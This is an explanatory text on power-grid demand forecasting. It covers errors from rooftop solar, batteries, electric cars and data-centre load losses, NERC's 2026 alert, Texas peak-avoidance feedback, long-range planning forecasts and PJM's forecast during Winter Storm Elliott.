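The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Great Britain's transmission grid, averages the absolute error of its day-ahead demand forecast over all half-hours. NESO's *Incentives BP3 End-Scheme Report* (2026) gives an average error of 682 MW for the year to March 2026, compared with 628 MW over the previous five years. The corresponding figures for March alone are 985 MW and 793 MW. NESO names day-ahead solar forecasts as the largest contributor to the error and says that changing or complicated cloud makes them less accurate. Its solar figures include small solar farms on local networks as well as rooftops.

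The timing of the errors fits the example. On each of the three worst days in March, NESO attributed the error to solar in the middle of the day, although on 29 March it also under-forecast the evening peak. Solar output peaked at 10.8 GW on 28 March, 4.1 GW on the 29th and 9.5 GW on the 30th. The month's largest error, 5.5 GW, came early in the afternoon of the 29th. NESO adds that its accuracy did not depend simply on the amount of solar power. This would be expected if most of the error comes from misjudged cloud, since a reliably clear day is easy to forecast with any number of panels.

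The average error then grew to 805 MW from April to July 2026, against a five-year average of 608 MW, according to NESO's *Incentives July 2026 Report* (2026). In July alone it was 813 MW against 525 MW. NESO again called solar the largest influence. Its new solar models work well under clear or fully overcast skies but less well when conditions change. However, the July figure also reflects factors other than solar. A move to new computer systems disrupted the older forecasting tools, and the month's largest error, 4.1 GW on 1 July, fell in the early evening on a day when NESO attributed the main errors to wind.

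The average day-ahead error has also risen over the longer term. The energy analysis site Watt-Logic (2026) puts it at around 600 MW in the early years of its data and 800 MW in the first half of 2026. It suggests solar, batteries, electric-car charging and flexible demand as likely reasons, but does not estimate how much each contributes.

NESO attributes the solar errors mainly to the weather forecast, so most of this evidence concerns the growing scatter rather than an outdated model. NESO's reports do not show how much error would remain if cloud forecasts were perfect. Its *Energy Forecasting Strategy* (2025), a consultation draft, projects that installed wind and solar capacity will double by 2030 and that errors in megawatts will grow roughly in proportion. It also acknowledges that buying weather forecasts from a single supplier created "a critical and single source of error". NESO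 has started to use additional weather sources, which become more valuable as solar capacity grows because each error in the cloud forecast affects more panels.

### When midday becomes the low point

Grid demand used to be lowest at night. In New England, midday demand first fell below overnight demand on a cool, sunny day in April 2018. Great Britain's lowest demand in July 2026 was 12.9 GW, just before noon on the 12th, the day solar output reached 15.8 GW.

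The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the National Electricity Market in the country's east and south, reports net load as "operational demand" and consumption as "underlying demand". At noon on 4 October 2025, operational demand fell to a record low of 9,666 MW while rooftop panels produced an estimated 15,091 MW, or 61% of underlying demand, according to PV Tech's *Australia’s NEM sets minimum demand record as rooftop solar reaches 15GW* (2025). A year later, rooftop output reached 17,488 MW, according to pv magazine's *Rooftop solar reaches new highs across Australia* (2026). All else being equal, a model that still assumed the earlier output would have overestimated operational demand at that moment by about 2,400 MW, a quarter of the record low.

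In the first quarter of 2026, underlying demand rose by 1.2% to a quarterly record of 25,496 MW, while operational demand stayed about the same, according to AEMO's *Quarterly Energy Dynamics Q1 2026* (2026). Consumption and solar output had both grown, but average operational demand did not show either change.

At 1:30 p.m. on 31 August 2026, rooftop panels met 99.9% of South Australia's demand and left 2 MW for large power stations, a winter record (pv magazine, *Rooftop solar meets 99.9% of South Australia electricity demand*, 2026). Percentage errors stop being useful at such levels. A forecast of 52 MW would have missed by only 50 MW, an excellent result for a whole state, but the error would have been 2,500% of the demand left for those stations. Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) can therefore rise just because panels have reduced the denominator, so operators of grids with a lot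 of rooftop solar need to judge forecasts in megawatts.

When a forecast overestimates midday demand, the grid has a surplus of power. Power stations that were expected to run have to reduce output or shut down, but many cannot run below a minimum level, and the operator must keep some running to control voltage. NESO's voltage costs rose by £6.5 million between June and July 2026, to £40.8 million, as strong solar output reduced the demand left for the transmission grid. Much of that cost would arise even with a perfect forecast, but an inaccurate one gives the operator less time to arrange the cheapest response. *Mild winter and abundant rooftop solar sends grid demand to record lows* (Vorrath and Hannam, 2026) reports that AEMO repeated its call for more flexibility, storage and transmission after the South Australian record.

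### Retraining, adding capacity, or forecasting solar separately

The simplest repair is to retrain the model on recent net load. This needs no information about the panels, but the model always lags behind their growth. Suppose capacity grows by 500 MW a year and engineers retrain once a year on the previous twelve months. On average, the data then reflect the fleet as it was about six months before retraining. On the first day, the model omits 250 MW of panels, which makes its forecast for a clear midday 175 MW too high. By the end of the year, it omits 750 MW and the forecast is 525 MW too high.

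Retraining every day on the same twelve-month window would keep the error near 175 MW. Using just the last 30 days would reduce it to about 15 MW, but the model would learn from only one month of one season, perhaps with very few cloudy weekends. Updating the model continually, as in the French case, involves a similar compromise. If the update corrects only the overall level of demand, the forecast also fails when the weather changes, as it did for the model that relied on yesterday's demand.

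The other two repairs use the installed capacity directly. One keeps a single model of net load and adds capacity as an input:

net load = consumption effects − c · K · s

K is the installed capacity, s is the forecast strength of the sunshine and c is a coefficient estimated in training. K and s have to be multiplied because if K were a separate term, more panels would also lower the forecast at midnight. The forecast changes as soon as someone enters a new value of K. Unlike a decision tree, the equation can handle values of K that never occurred in training.

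*Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026) added data from California's register of solar customers to neural networks that forecast net load, but the forecasts improved only marginally. Their forecasts still did not follow weather-driven changes in solar output well. The paper concludes that static capacity data are not enough to separate consumption from solar output and recommends building the physical relationship into the model. One plausible reason for the small improvement is that capacity changes little from day to day, so the networks had few examples from which to learn to multiply capacity by sunshine.

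The third repair is to forecast consumption and solar output with separate models and subtract the solar output from the consumption. The solar model predicts output per megawatt of panels, and the operator multiplies that by current capacity. In the example, 3,000 MW of panels at 70% output produce 2,100 MW, so the demand forecast for a clear midday is 7,900 MW. When capacity reaches 3,500 MW, the demand forecast falls to 7,550 MW without retraining. This works because the amount a panel produces in given sunshine changes slowly, and almost all of the growth in solar output comes from added panels.

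*SolarBoost* (2025) applies the same idea to many small panels spread over a region. It divides the region into a grid and estimates, for each area, a capacity that can change over time and a function that converts weather into output per unit of capacity. *SolarBoost* describes growth in capacity as a source of concept drift, and estimating capacity separately from the function lets the forecast follow that growth.

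*Solar Photovoltaic Assessment with Large Language Model* (2025) trained two neural networks of the same design to forecast net load an hour ahead for homes in Houston, using the previous week's data. One received only net load. The other also received past solar output, a simple forecast of the next hour's output, and a marker for whether panels were present. The second network had much smaller errors around midday and similar accuracy at night, as the worked example would suggest. But the researchers added simulated solar output to some of the data, and they gave the second network exact figures for past output, which a grid operator would normally have to estimate.

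An operator also has no direct record of consumption on which to train the other half of the forecast. It has to reconstruct consumption by adding estimated solar output back to measured net load, so both halves depend on the register of panels. Moderate mistakes in the register cause only limited forecast errors. If the register always misses a tenth of the panels, part of the error cancels, because the reconstructed consumption also leaves out the missing panels' output. After capacity grows from 1,000 to 3,000 MW, the forecast for a clear midday is 140 MW too high, a tenth of the old model's error. If the register is complete but three months late, and capacity grows by 500 MW a year, the error is about 90 MW.

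Forecasters need a current register of rooftop solar, not just a projection of past growth, because installation rates can change quickly. Australians installed 1.0 GW in the second quarter of 2026, 74% more than a year earlier (Clean Energy Regulator, *Consumer energy resources*, 2026). Forecasters also need to know where the panels are, because cloud rarely covers a whole region evenly. ISO New England began tracking capacity by county in its ten-year solar forecast (ISO New England, *2025 Final PV Forecast*, 2025).

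Even a good register of rooftop solar does not remove the errors caused by unexpected cloud cover. ISO New England has included rooftop solar in its daily forecasting models since 2019 and still reports difficulty when cloud cover differs from the weather forecast. An operator can allow for these errors by holding more reserve on days when cloud cover is uncertain. NESO is introducing a method that does this with probabilistic forecasts, which give a range of possible outcomes and their likelihood. It estimates that the new method will save £2.5 million a month compared with its current one.

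### Home batteries and electric cars

With home batteries, net load no longer depends only on current sunshine and household demand. If batteries in the example charge at 600 MW on a clear midday, net load is 8,500 MW, and a forecast that subtracts all the solar output is 600 MW too low. When the batteries fill up, perhaps at 1 p.m., net load drops by 600 MW without any change in the weather. On a cloudy day they may never fill, and their owners then draw more from the grid that evening. The forecast error after dark is therefore no longer zero, and a forecast of the evening peak has to account for midday cloud cover.

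Home batteries are already changing demand on Australia's grid. By the end of June 2026, a government programme had supported 389,137 of them, with a total capacity 41% higher than three months earlier, according to Energy-Storage.news' *NEM battery price spreads fall 85% in a year* (2026). During the evening peak, homes with panels and a battery imported on average 0.7 kW less than homes with panels alone. If all 389,137 matched that average, they would reduce the evening peak by about 270 MW. The Melbourne Energy Institute's *QED Q2 2026 MEI Briefing* (2026) shows operational demand moving from the evening into the daytime over the year, as home batteries changed when their owners drew power from the grid.

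New panels may also affect demand differently from old ones. More than 80% of the small solar systems installed in Australia in April 2026 came with a battery, according to the Clean Energy Regulator's *Quarterly Carbon Market Report June Quarter 2026* (2026), although households were hurrying to install them before the subsidy rules changed. A model trained on homes with panels but no batteries will overestimate how much a new megawatt of panels lowers midday demand. A register of panels would therefore have to record batteries too, but it still would not show when they charge, which depends on their settings and on electricity prices.

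Electric cars add consumption, which can hide the effect of rooftop solar on metered demand. Suppose a region gains 1,000 MW of panels, and drivers start using 700 MW to charge their cars at midday. On a clear day the new panels produce 700 MW, which offsets the charging, so the old forecast looks accurate. On a cloudy day they produce only 150 MW, and metered demand is 550 MW above the forecast. An operator who checked the model during a sunny month would not see this error coming.

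ISO New England estimates the parts of the mixture separately in its ten-year forecast. The American Public Power Association lists six: ordinary use in homes and businesses, electric vehicles, electric heating, rooftop solar, large new loads, and batteries paired with solar. The operator added the last two in 2026. Each part needs its own data, and there is still little for batteries, since the region has only about 111 MW of them behind customers' meters, according to Utility Dive.

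## Data centres and other very large loads

Large new loads differ most from the other five parts of New England's forecast because each one is a single customer. They include data centres and cryptocurrency mines, which engineers call computational loads. A 500 MW data centre uses about as much power as 500,000 homes that average 1 kW each. A model trained on millions of small customers can forecast such a site's demand poorly while its forecasts for everyone else stay accurate.

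### Many small customers and a few large ones

The total demand of half a million homes is easy to predict, even though each home's demand is hard to predict, because independent variations largely cancel out. Suppose each home's demand averages 1 kW and varies independently with a standard deviation of 1 kW. The standard deviation of the total is then 1 kW × √500,000, or about 0.7 MW in 500 MW. Variations that homes share, such as heating in cold weather and cooking in the early evening, do not cancel out, but they follow temperature and time of day, which are the model's inputs.

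One owner controls the whole 500 MW load at a data centre. Several sites may also change their demand together in response to events that a weather-driven model has no input for, such as a high electricity price or a brief drop in voltage. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's grids, describes another link between sites in its guideline *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026). Distant data centres may share one computing job, and if a voltage dip interrupts the job at one site, demand falls at all of them, including those that had no dip. NERC adds that this cause is not well documented.

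A data centre's demand depends less on the weather than a home's, because its servers draw power according to their workload and mainly the cooling equipment responds to outdoor heat. A model that treats a new data centre as ordinary growth in demand can therefore exaggerate the effect of the weather. Suppose a new site raises a region's demand at mild temperatures from 5,000 to 5,500 MW, and the model scales its whole forecast up by 10%. If the region used to need 100 MW more for each degree of warming in summer, the model now adds 110 MW. On a day ten degrees hotter, its forecast is 100 MW too high, minus any extra power the site uses for cooling.

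Demand also grows in steps, as owners fill one hall after another with servers, and it can change within seconds. The guideline asks owners for a schedule of the capacity they expect to switch on each month or year, the fastest rates at which their demand can rise and fall, and demand profiles at intervals shorter than an hour. A 400 MW drop that lasts three minutes lowers the hourly average by only 20 MW, so fast changes are hard to see in hourly data. Where tenants rent space for their own servers, even the data centre's operator may have trouble predicting its demand.

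### A new site in last week's demand

Suppose a model forecasts each hour's demand as 80% of the demand in the same hour a week earlier, plus weather and calendar effects. A data centre connects and draws a steady 500 MW. Some weeks later it disconnects without warning for a few hours, then reconnects.

| Period | Site's demand (MW) | Amount included in the forecast (MW) | Residual (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
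| First week after connection | 500 | 0 | +500 |
| Later weeks | 500 | 400 | +100 |
| Hours of the disconnection | 0 | 400 | −400 |
| The same hours one week later | 500 | 0 | +500 |

After a week, the model's forecasts account for most of the added load, even without retraining. They remain 100 MW too low until the model is retrained, because training fixed the weight of last week's demand at 0.8 and the other terms still describe the old customers.

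The disconnection causes one forecast error when it happens and another a week later, when the gap in the data makes the forecast too low. Engineers can prevent the second error by replacing the affected measurements before the model uses them, but this does not prevent the first, because nothing in the previous week's demand indicates that the site is about to disconnect.

Owners usually announce a connection in advance, so an operator can add the planned demand to the forecast by hand. But if nobody removes the adjustment after the first week, the forecast will count the site almost twice, with 500 MW from the adjustment and 400 MW from last week's data. A cleaner method is to subtract the site's metered demand from the historical record, forecast the remaining customers with the weather model, and add a separate forecast for the site. Rooftop solar is also forecast separately, but a large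 site has its own meter, which makes the subtraction far more reliable.

### Data centres that disconnected together

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, a device that diverts surges to the ground, failed on a 230 kV line in the area of the Virginia utility Dominion. Many faults on overhead lines are temporary, so automatic equipment switches a line back on after a short pause in case the fault has gone. This fault was permanent, and each attempt caused another short circuit, for a total of six in 82 seconds. Protective equipment correctly cleared each one within 42 to 66 milliseconds, but the voltage nearby fell to between 25% and 40% of normal each time.

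NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025) found that about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand left the grid during a series of voltage dips, and that no utility equipment had disconnected any of it. Data centres have battery systems that take over when the voltage dips, and most return the load to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. Some sites also count the dips and, typically after three within a minute, switch to backup power until someone reconnects them by hand. In this incident, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW dropped off at that moment and stayed off for hours.

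A sudden loss of demand leaves the grid with too much generation, the opposite of what happens when a power station fails. Frequency rose from 60 Hz to 60.047 Hz and voltage to 7% above normal. Neither was dangerous, but operators had to lower the voltage by switching off capacitor banks, which support it. NERC notes that engineers had planned the grid for large losses of generation, and that it had not previously lost so much demand at once after a fault.

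In 2025, two such reductions exceeded 1,000 MW and many more exceeded 100 MW, according to the American Public Power Association. Utility Dive reports that NERC put one in February at 1,800 MW. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C., reported a reduction of about 1,500 MW on 17 February, which was probably the same event.

PJM's largest event came on 22 July 2026, and PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* (2026) gives the preliminary findings. At 7:56 a.m. a mechanical failure caused a fault on a 230 kV line in northern Virginia, and 2,970 MW of data centres began to transfer to backup power. The loss of that load raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to drop off the grid. PJM's total demand fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW, a little less than the sum of the two waves. Operators reduced generation and restored the balance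 within nine minutes, inside the 30-minute limit. A day-ahead forecast that was exactly right just before the fault would have been almost 4% too high just after it.

### Simulations that left out customers' equipment

NERC has analysed many such losses since 2022. Its *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) states that they "were not predicted through the current planning studies".

The models in those studies are mostly engineering simulations, not machine-learning models trained on past demand. A planner enters the characteristics of generators, lines and customers' equipment into a set of physical equations, introduces a fault, and calculates voltage and frequency over the following seconds. Even if the simulation represents the lines and generators correctly, it will fail to predict a loss of 1,500 MW if it treats data centres as ordinary industrial customers, with no battery systems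 and no rule for counting voltage dips.

This resembles model drift in that the customers changed while the model's description of them stayed the same. However, engineers can compare a demand forecast with a new measurement every hour, and the residuals can reveal the problem. They can compare a fault simulation with reality only when a fault occurs, so an error in it may go unnoticed for years. Retraining would not correct the simulation, because the missing information is in the settings of the customers' equipment. If a site's settings were absent from the start, the simulation was wrong from the day the site connected, which is closer to bias than to drift. The disconnections therefore do not show how often machine learning models fail on power grids, although a model trained on the results of such simulations would have the same omissions.

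*3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026), a POWER Magazine commentary by Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, describes what the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, recommends when planners do not know a site's settings. They assume that the site disconnects if the voltage falls below 75% of normal for at least 20 milliseconds, and that it stays disconnected for the rest of the simulation.

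This assumption would predict a lasting loss of demand at the first dip in the July 2024 event, but most of the lasting loss came at the third. The assumption is cautious about how much demand is at risk. However, a planner who relied on it would not discover that longer pauses between attempts to restore the line might have kept much of the demand connected.

Savalia attributes the simultaneous response to owners copying designs from campus to campus. Adding more sites does not average out their behaviour if they all react to the same voltage in the same way.

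### NERC's alert and guideline of May 2026

On 4 May 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its highest level, which it had used only twice before. NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) required grid companies to acknowledge the alert by 11 May and to report by 3 August on how far they had carried out its seven actions. The actions are not compulsory, and NERC will not penalise companies that do not take them. NERC had found through an earlier alert, in September 2025, that companies generally lacked adequate procedures for computational loads.

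Under the alert, planners should model computational loads separately from other industrial customers, and the computers separately from the cooling. They should collect each site's expected growth, its fastest changes in demand, its protective settings, and the conditions under which it reconnects. At a minimum, they should use PERC1, a standard model of electronic equipment that stops drawing power during a disturbance and later reconnects, or an equally capable model. They should then identify the faults that could make many sites disconnect, and tell operators how much demand each fault could remove.

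Owners of transmission lines should test the sites before they enter service and install recorders that capture how the sites behave during faults. Operators should set up direct communication with the sites.

One action in the alert addresses drift directly. Planners study the grid every year, and certain kinds of change trigger an additional review. The alert calls for these triggers to also include growth in a site's demand, new settings or equipment, and conversion to a significantly different use, for example from cryptocurrency mining to AI training. Such a conversion could make the simulation obsolete without changing the site's owner, meter or maximum demand.

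The guideline is voluntary and broader. It distinguishes verification, which checks that a model's settings match the documents for the equipment, from validation, which compares the simulation with measurements. A model can pass verification and fail validation if the documents leave something out. The guideline also recommends that owners replace the design-stage model with one of the site as built, and update it after later changes. *What NERC's Emerging Large Load Guidance Means for Electric Utilities* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that the guideline recommends short-term forecasting, real-time monitoring and analysis after each event, so that review continues once a site has connected.

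On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest disconnection, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit its first enforceable standards for computational loads by the end of the year. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that the draft standards would apply to sites of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kV or above. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to the commission in November.

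According to PJM Inside Lines, the first NERC standards will probably omit the most relevant requirement, which is that sites stay connected through specified disturbances. That requirement should follow in 2027. Wind and solar plants needed similar rules earlier because their electronics also disconnected them during minor disturbances. PJM's November filing includes its own rules on staying connected, and Texas has had such rules in force since 1 August 2026.

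### Forecasts that change demand in Texas

Large customers also reduce their demand deliberately. Texas has long divided much of the cost of its transmission network according to how much power each large customer draws in four 15-minute intervals, when demand on the whole grid reaches its monthly peak in June, July, August and September. A customer that uses little power in those intervals pays much less the following year. It cannot know in advance which interval will count, so it watches the forecasts and cuts its demand on every afternoon that might set the monthly peak. A cryptocurrency mine can do this easily by pausing its computers.

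The forecast then alters the outcome it was meant to predict:

D = D₀ − R(F)

D₀ is the demand that would occur without any customer response, F is the forecast, R(F) is the reduction in demand that the forecast causes, and D is the demand that the operator measures. Suppose D₀ is 85,000 MW, and customers together cut 2,500 MW if the forecast is at least 84,000 MW. No single number is then a correct forecast. If the operator forecasts 85,000 MW, customers respond and demand is 82,500 MW. If the operator allows for this response and forecasts 82,500 MW, nobody responds and demand is 85,000 MW.

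A correct forecast exists if customers respond gradually. Suppose they cut 0.5 MW for each megawatt by which the forecast exceeds 82,000 MW. A forecast of 84,000 MW then reduces demand by 1,000 MW, from 85,000 MW to the 84,000 MW forecast. An operator who started with a forecast of 85,000 MW could approach this figure by repeatedly replacing the forecast with the demand it would produce, since each revision halves the error and reverses its sign. If customers cut more than 1 MW for each megawatt above 82,000 MW, each revision would instead increase the error. Customers may also use other companies' forecasts, so the operator does not control their response through its own forecast alone.

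A large amount of demand could respond. In conference slides published by NERC (2026), ERCOT listed 5,728 MW of large loads in operation in February 2026. That figure is the most those sites could withdraw, and their actual withdrawals at peaks may be lower. Older factories can also respond.

These reductions also distort the training data, most of all on the hottest days. Suppose demand without any response would be 82,000 MW at 38°C, 85,000 MW at 40°C and 88,000 MW at 42°C. Customers cut nothing at 38°C and 2,500 MW at 40°C, so the recorded demand is 82,000 MW and 82,500 MW. A straight line through these two points rises by 250 MW per degree instead of the true 1,500 MW, and predicts 83,000 MW at 42°C. If customers again cut 2,500 MW, actual demand is 85,500 MW and the forecast is 2,500 MW too low. If they do not respond, the forecast is 5,000 MW too low.

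Customers might stop responding for reasons unrelated to the weather, such as a change in how Texas sets the charges or a rise in the price of Bitcoin that makes the charges worth paying. Either would be concept drift, and it would appear when supply is tightest.

Ordinary accuracy checks are also misleading here. In the example with the 84,000 MW threshold, a forecast of 85,000 MW is 2,500 MW above measured demand, even though it exactly matches what customers would have used if the forecast had not been issued. Retraining on that error would make the model underestimate demand on hot days.

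A better approach is to keep hourly data for the large sites, estimate what each would have drawn without the response, and add the difference back before training. The estimate is fairly easy for a site that otherwise runs at constant power, but harder for a factory with changing shifts. ERCOT already forecasts large flexible consumers separately, using the seven averaged models described earlier, so the effect of their decisions is at least not mixed with the effect of weather on everyone else.

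### Forecasts for years ahead

Operators use day-ahead forecasts to schedule existing power stations. Forecasts for years ahead, which guide decisions about which power stations and lines to build, rest on different evidence. PJM's day-ahead errors, for instance, are a poor guide to the accuracy of its 2030 forecast, because many of the data centres expected by then do not appear in records of past demand. Planners therefore collect developers' requests to connect, judge which projects will go ahead, and add the expected demand from those projects to a forecast of ordinary demand.

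The result depends heavily on those judgements. In PJM's 2025 forecast, peak demand grows by 32 GW from 2024 to 2030, and data centres account for 30 GW of that growth, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026).

Requests to connect overstate future demand. Some developers apply to several utilities for the same project and keep the fastest or cheapest offer, while others lose their financing or use less power than they requested. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Why data center growth forecasts are essential* cites AEP Ohio, a utility whose queue shrank from 30 GW to 13 GW after it imposed extra requirements on applicants in 2025.

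Even with realistic completion probabilities, the range of possible demand is wide. Ten proposed sites of 500 MW, each with a 40% chance of completion, have an expected demand of 2,000 MW and a standard deviation of about 775 MW if each site's completion is independent of the others. The completions probably are not independent, since a fall in demand for AI services could stop most of the projects at once.

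In May, PJM (2026) published a *Load Forecast Accuracy Report* that compares its large-load forecasts with outcomes. The table covers the four utility zones that have both a forecast and published measurements for the July 2025 peak.

| Zone | 2025 forecast (MW) | Actual peak (MW) | Difference (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion | 4,970 | 5,563 | +593 |
| American Electric Power | 1,761 | 1,726 | −35 |
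| Commonwealth Edison | 546 | 623 | +77 |
| Public Service Electric & Gas | 289 | 255 | −34 |
| Total | 7,566 | 8,167 | +601 |

Actual demand was about 8% above the forecast, almost entirely because of Dominion, which accounted for 68% of the measured total. *Data Center Accuracy Report*, a presentation by a PJM analyst (Boyd, 2026), says the forecasts may include some large customers other than data centres. If so, the forecast for data centres alone was even further below the actual figure. The comparison is a weak test of forecasts for 2030 because it covers only a few months ahead, at sites that were mostly running or nearly finished.

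In January 2026, by contrast, PJM cut its forecast of peak demand in summer 2027 from about 164 GW to about 160 GW, because some projects in the earlier forecast had no firm electricity service or construction commitments, according to Bloomberg's *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom* (2026). PJM made the cut before that summer, so it reflects a change of judgement rather than a measured error. It is also compatible with the 2025 result, because existing data centres can fill up faster than planners expected while many proposed ones are never built.

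PJM uses its forecast to decide how much generating capacity to buy in advance, so a forecast that is too high wastes money and one that is too low risks a shortage. Its auction for 2027–28 cost $16.4 billion and still fell 6 GW short of the required reserves. The lower forecast reduces that shortfall, but the head of a forecasting company told Bloomberg that about 2 GW would remain. If demand exceeded the lower forecast, PJM would have less spare capacity on the days it was most needed.

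Forecasters can also overestimate demand, as they did in the Pacific Northwest in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Electricity demand there had grown by 7% a year for two decades, enough to double every ten years, and they assumed that this growth would continue. A public power agency in Washington State started building five nuclear plants, but the energy shocks of the mid-1970s ended the trend, and the agency completed only one. In 1983 it announced that it could not repay $2.25 billion of bonds, and some customers in the region are still paying for the unfinished reactors. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article recommends planning for a range of possible growth, and requiring data-centre developers to pay deposits and to pay for power they reserve but do not use.

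## The demand forecast for Winter Storm Elliott, December 2022

A faulty day-ahead forecast can contribute to an emergency within hours, much sooner than a faulty planning forecast, which may take years to cause harm. On 23 and 24 December 2022, Winter Storm Elliott, an Arctic front, crossed the eastern United States. PJM underestimated peak demand by more than 9,000 MW on both days, while about a quarter of the generating capacity in its region failed. PJM narrowly avoided disconnecting customers, but six utilities to its south and west disconnected some of theirs.

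The two main accounts are PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023) and the *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023) by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and NERC.

### From a forecast to disconnected customers

PJM decides in two steps which power stations to start. First, its day-ahead market schedules stations by matching their offers with electricity suppliers' demand bids. Then, after 4:15 p.m., PJM compares that schedule with its own demand forecast and starts more stations if the schedule does not cover the forecast plus reserve. A forecast that is 5,000 MW too low can therefore leave up to 5,000 MW of generating capacity switched off.

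Part of the reserve comes from stations that are running below full output and can respond within minutes. Combustion turbines can start at short notice. Other stations need so much notice that the operator cannot use them once the day has begun.

If the reserve runs short, PJM can take a series of emergency steps in whatever order suits the situation. It can stop exports, borrow reserve from neighbouring grids, buy emergency power and tell stations to exceed their normal maximum output. It can also call on demand response, meaning customers it pays in advance for a commitment to cut their use, and appeal to the public to save electricity. The last two steps are lowering the voltage, which would have saved about 1.3% of demand during the storm, and disconnecting customers.

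To forecast demand, PJM first averages three companies' weather predictions for 28 weather stations, weighting them by past performance. Several models, each trained on three years of data, turn the weather into separate demand forecasts, which PJM combines in a second weighted average. PJM does not name the types of model. Its staff then adjust the combined forecast by hand, especially around holidays, when the models are less accurate.

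### 23 and 24 December

The table compares PJM's forecasts with what happened. Actual demand includes the amount that demand response removed.

| | 23 December | 24 December |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast peak (MW) | 126,968 | 121,723 |
| Actual peak (MW) | 136,010 | 131,113 |
| Residual (MW) | +9,042 | +9,390 |
| Error as share of demand | 6.6% | 7.2% |
| Capacity PJM expected to have (MW) | about 158,000 | about 155,700 |

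Manual adjustments improved the forecast for 23 December and probably worsened the one for 24 December. On 22 December, staff raised the next day's forecast from 124,600 MW to about 127,000 MW, and their preliminary forecast for the 24th was 124,000 MW. When demand came in below the forecast on the morning of the 23rd, staff concluded that the holiday was responsible and that its effect would continue. The final forecast for the 24th was about 2,300 MW lower than the preliminary one.

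The front was still moving into the region that morning, so those residuals gave little information about demand in severe cold. A model that corrects itself from recent errors, like the Kalman filters tested in France, could have made the same mistake. A forecast made on the morning of the 23rd was 8.6% too low for 8 a.m. on the 24th, close to the hour when supply was tightest, according to a presentation by the energy economist Paul Sotkiewicz.

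Power stations began to fail as demand rose. From about 2 p.m. on the 23rd, PJM lost roughly 1,800 MW of generation an hour. It used its fast reserve for almost two hours from 4:17 p.m., cut exports, and borrowed up to 1,500 MW from grids in the north-east. At 5:30 p.m. it declared an emergency and called on demand response, which it expected to cut demand by 4,336 MW. The actual reduction was about 1,100 MW.

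Demand normally falls overnight, and PJM uses the spare power to pump water uphill for hydroelectric generation the next day. During Elliott, the lowest demand of the night was higher than the highest demand on any 24 December in the previous ten years, and PJM had underestimated it. With so many power stations out of service, PJM could not refill the reservoirs, so it had less generation for the morning.

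Shortly before midnight, PJM asked the public to save electricity, and at 4:20 a.m. it called on all its demand response. It expected about 7,400 MW and got about 2,400 MW. At 7:30 a.m. it warned the owners of transmission lines that it might have to disconnect customers. Demand reached its morning peak an hour later, and PJM met it without lowering the voltage.

### How much the forecast contributed

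Generator failures did more damage than the error in the demand forecast. On December 23, outages grew from 13,449 MW in the hour ending at 5 a.m. to 33,040 MW in the hour ending at 6 p.m., an increase of about 19,600 MW, or roughly twice the forecast error. By the next morning, about 47,000 MW was unavailable. PJM puts the failure rate at 24%, compared with a winter norm of about 4.7%. Natural gas plants accounted for about 70% of the failures.

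If all the expected capacity had run on the 24th, PJM would have had more than 24,000 MW to spare at the actual peak, so the forecast error alone would not have caused an emergency.

A perfect demand forecast might not have led PJM to make more power stations available. On the evening of December 23, PJM had about 3,000 MW of stations that it could no longer start in time, and another 1,692 MW under maintenance that it could have recalled only with 72 hours' notice. It had not started or recalled them earlier because it expected a large surplus. With a correct forecast of 136,000 MW, it would still have expected a surplus of about 22,000 MW.

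PJM misjudged supply more than demand. In 92% of the outages, the generator's owner gave less than an hour's notice or reported the failure afterwards. The estimates for demand response were also far too high. Both errors mattered more because demand was 9,000 MW above the forecast.

### Why other utilities disconnected customers

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility in the south-east, lost about 6,000 MW of generation by 8 a.m. on 23 December. Its demand reached a winter record that evening, but emergency imports kept its customers connected through the peak.

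Those imports shrank overnight. At 5:51 a.m. on the 24th, TVA ordered local utilities to disconnect about 5% of its peak demand, or 1,500 MW. It lost more imports 21 minutes later and doubled the order to 10%, which it estimated at 3,200 MW. TVA lifted the last of the order at 11:30 a.m.

FERC and NERC found that whether a grid had to disconnect customers often depended on how much it relied on imports. PJM normally exports power, so it could keep more of its own power. In the hour ending at 8 a.m. on December 24, it held back more than 9,000 MW of scheduled exports, about as much as its forecast error. It could not help TVA or Duke Energy, which were both disconnecting customers.

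An operator's forecast error can affect customers whose demand it does not forecast, as happened on a smaller scale in Kentucky. At 4:29 p.m. on December 23, PJM stopped sending 400 MW to the utilities LG&E and KU. TVA replaced the power but needed it back at 6 p.m. LG&E and KU then began disconnecting more than 300 MW of demand.

Utilities across the region disconnected a total of more than 5,400 MW of customer demand, though not all at the same time. It was the largest controlled disconnection recorded on the eastern US grid. At the worst moment, 90,500 MW of generation that had been available before the storm was out of service.

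### Drift or extrapolation

PJM attributes its forecast errors to the combination of extreme weather and a holiday, for which there were very few comparable past days. The models were trained on data from mid-2019 to mid-2022, and the cold was outside the range of that sample, so the models had to extrapolate.

Temperatures also fell by 29°F (16°C) in 12 hours, the sharpest drop in a decade, according to PJM's analysis as reported in Energy Connects' *Biggest US Grid Had 23% Power-Plant Failure in December Storm*. The training data contained no Christmas Eve that fell on a Saturday, because the last one was in 2016, before the data began.

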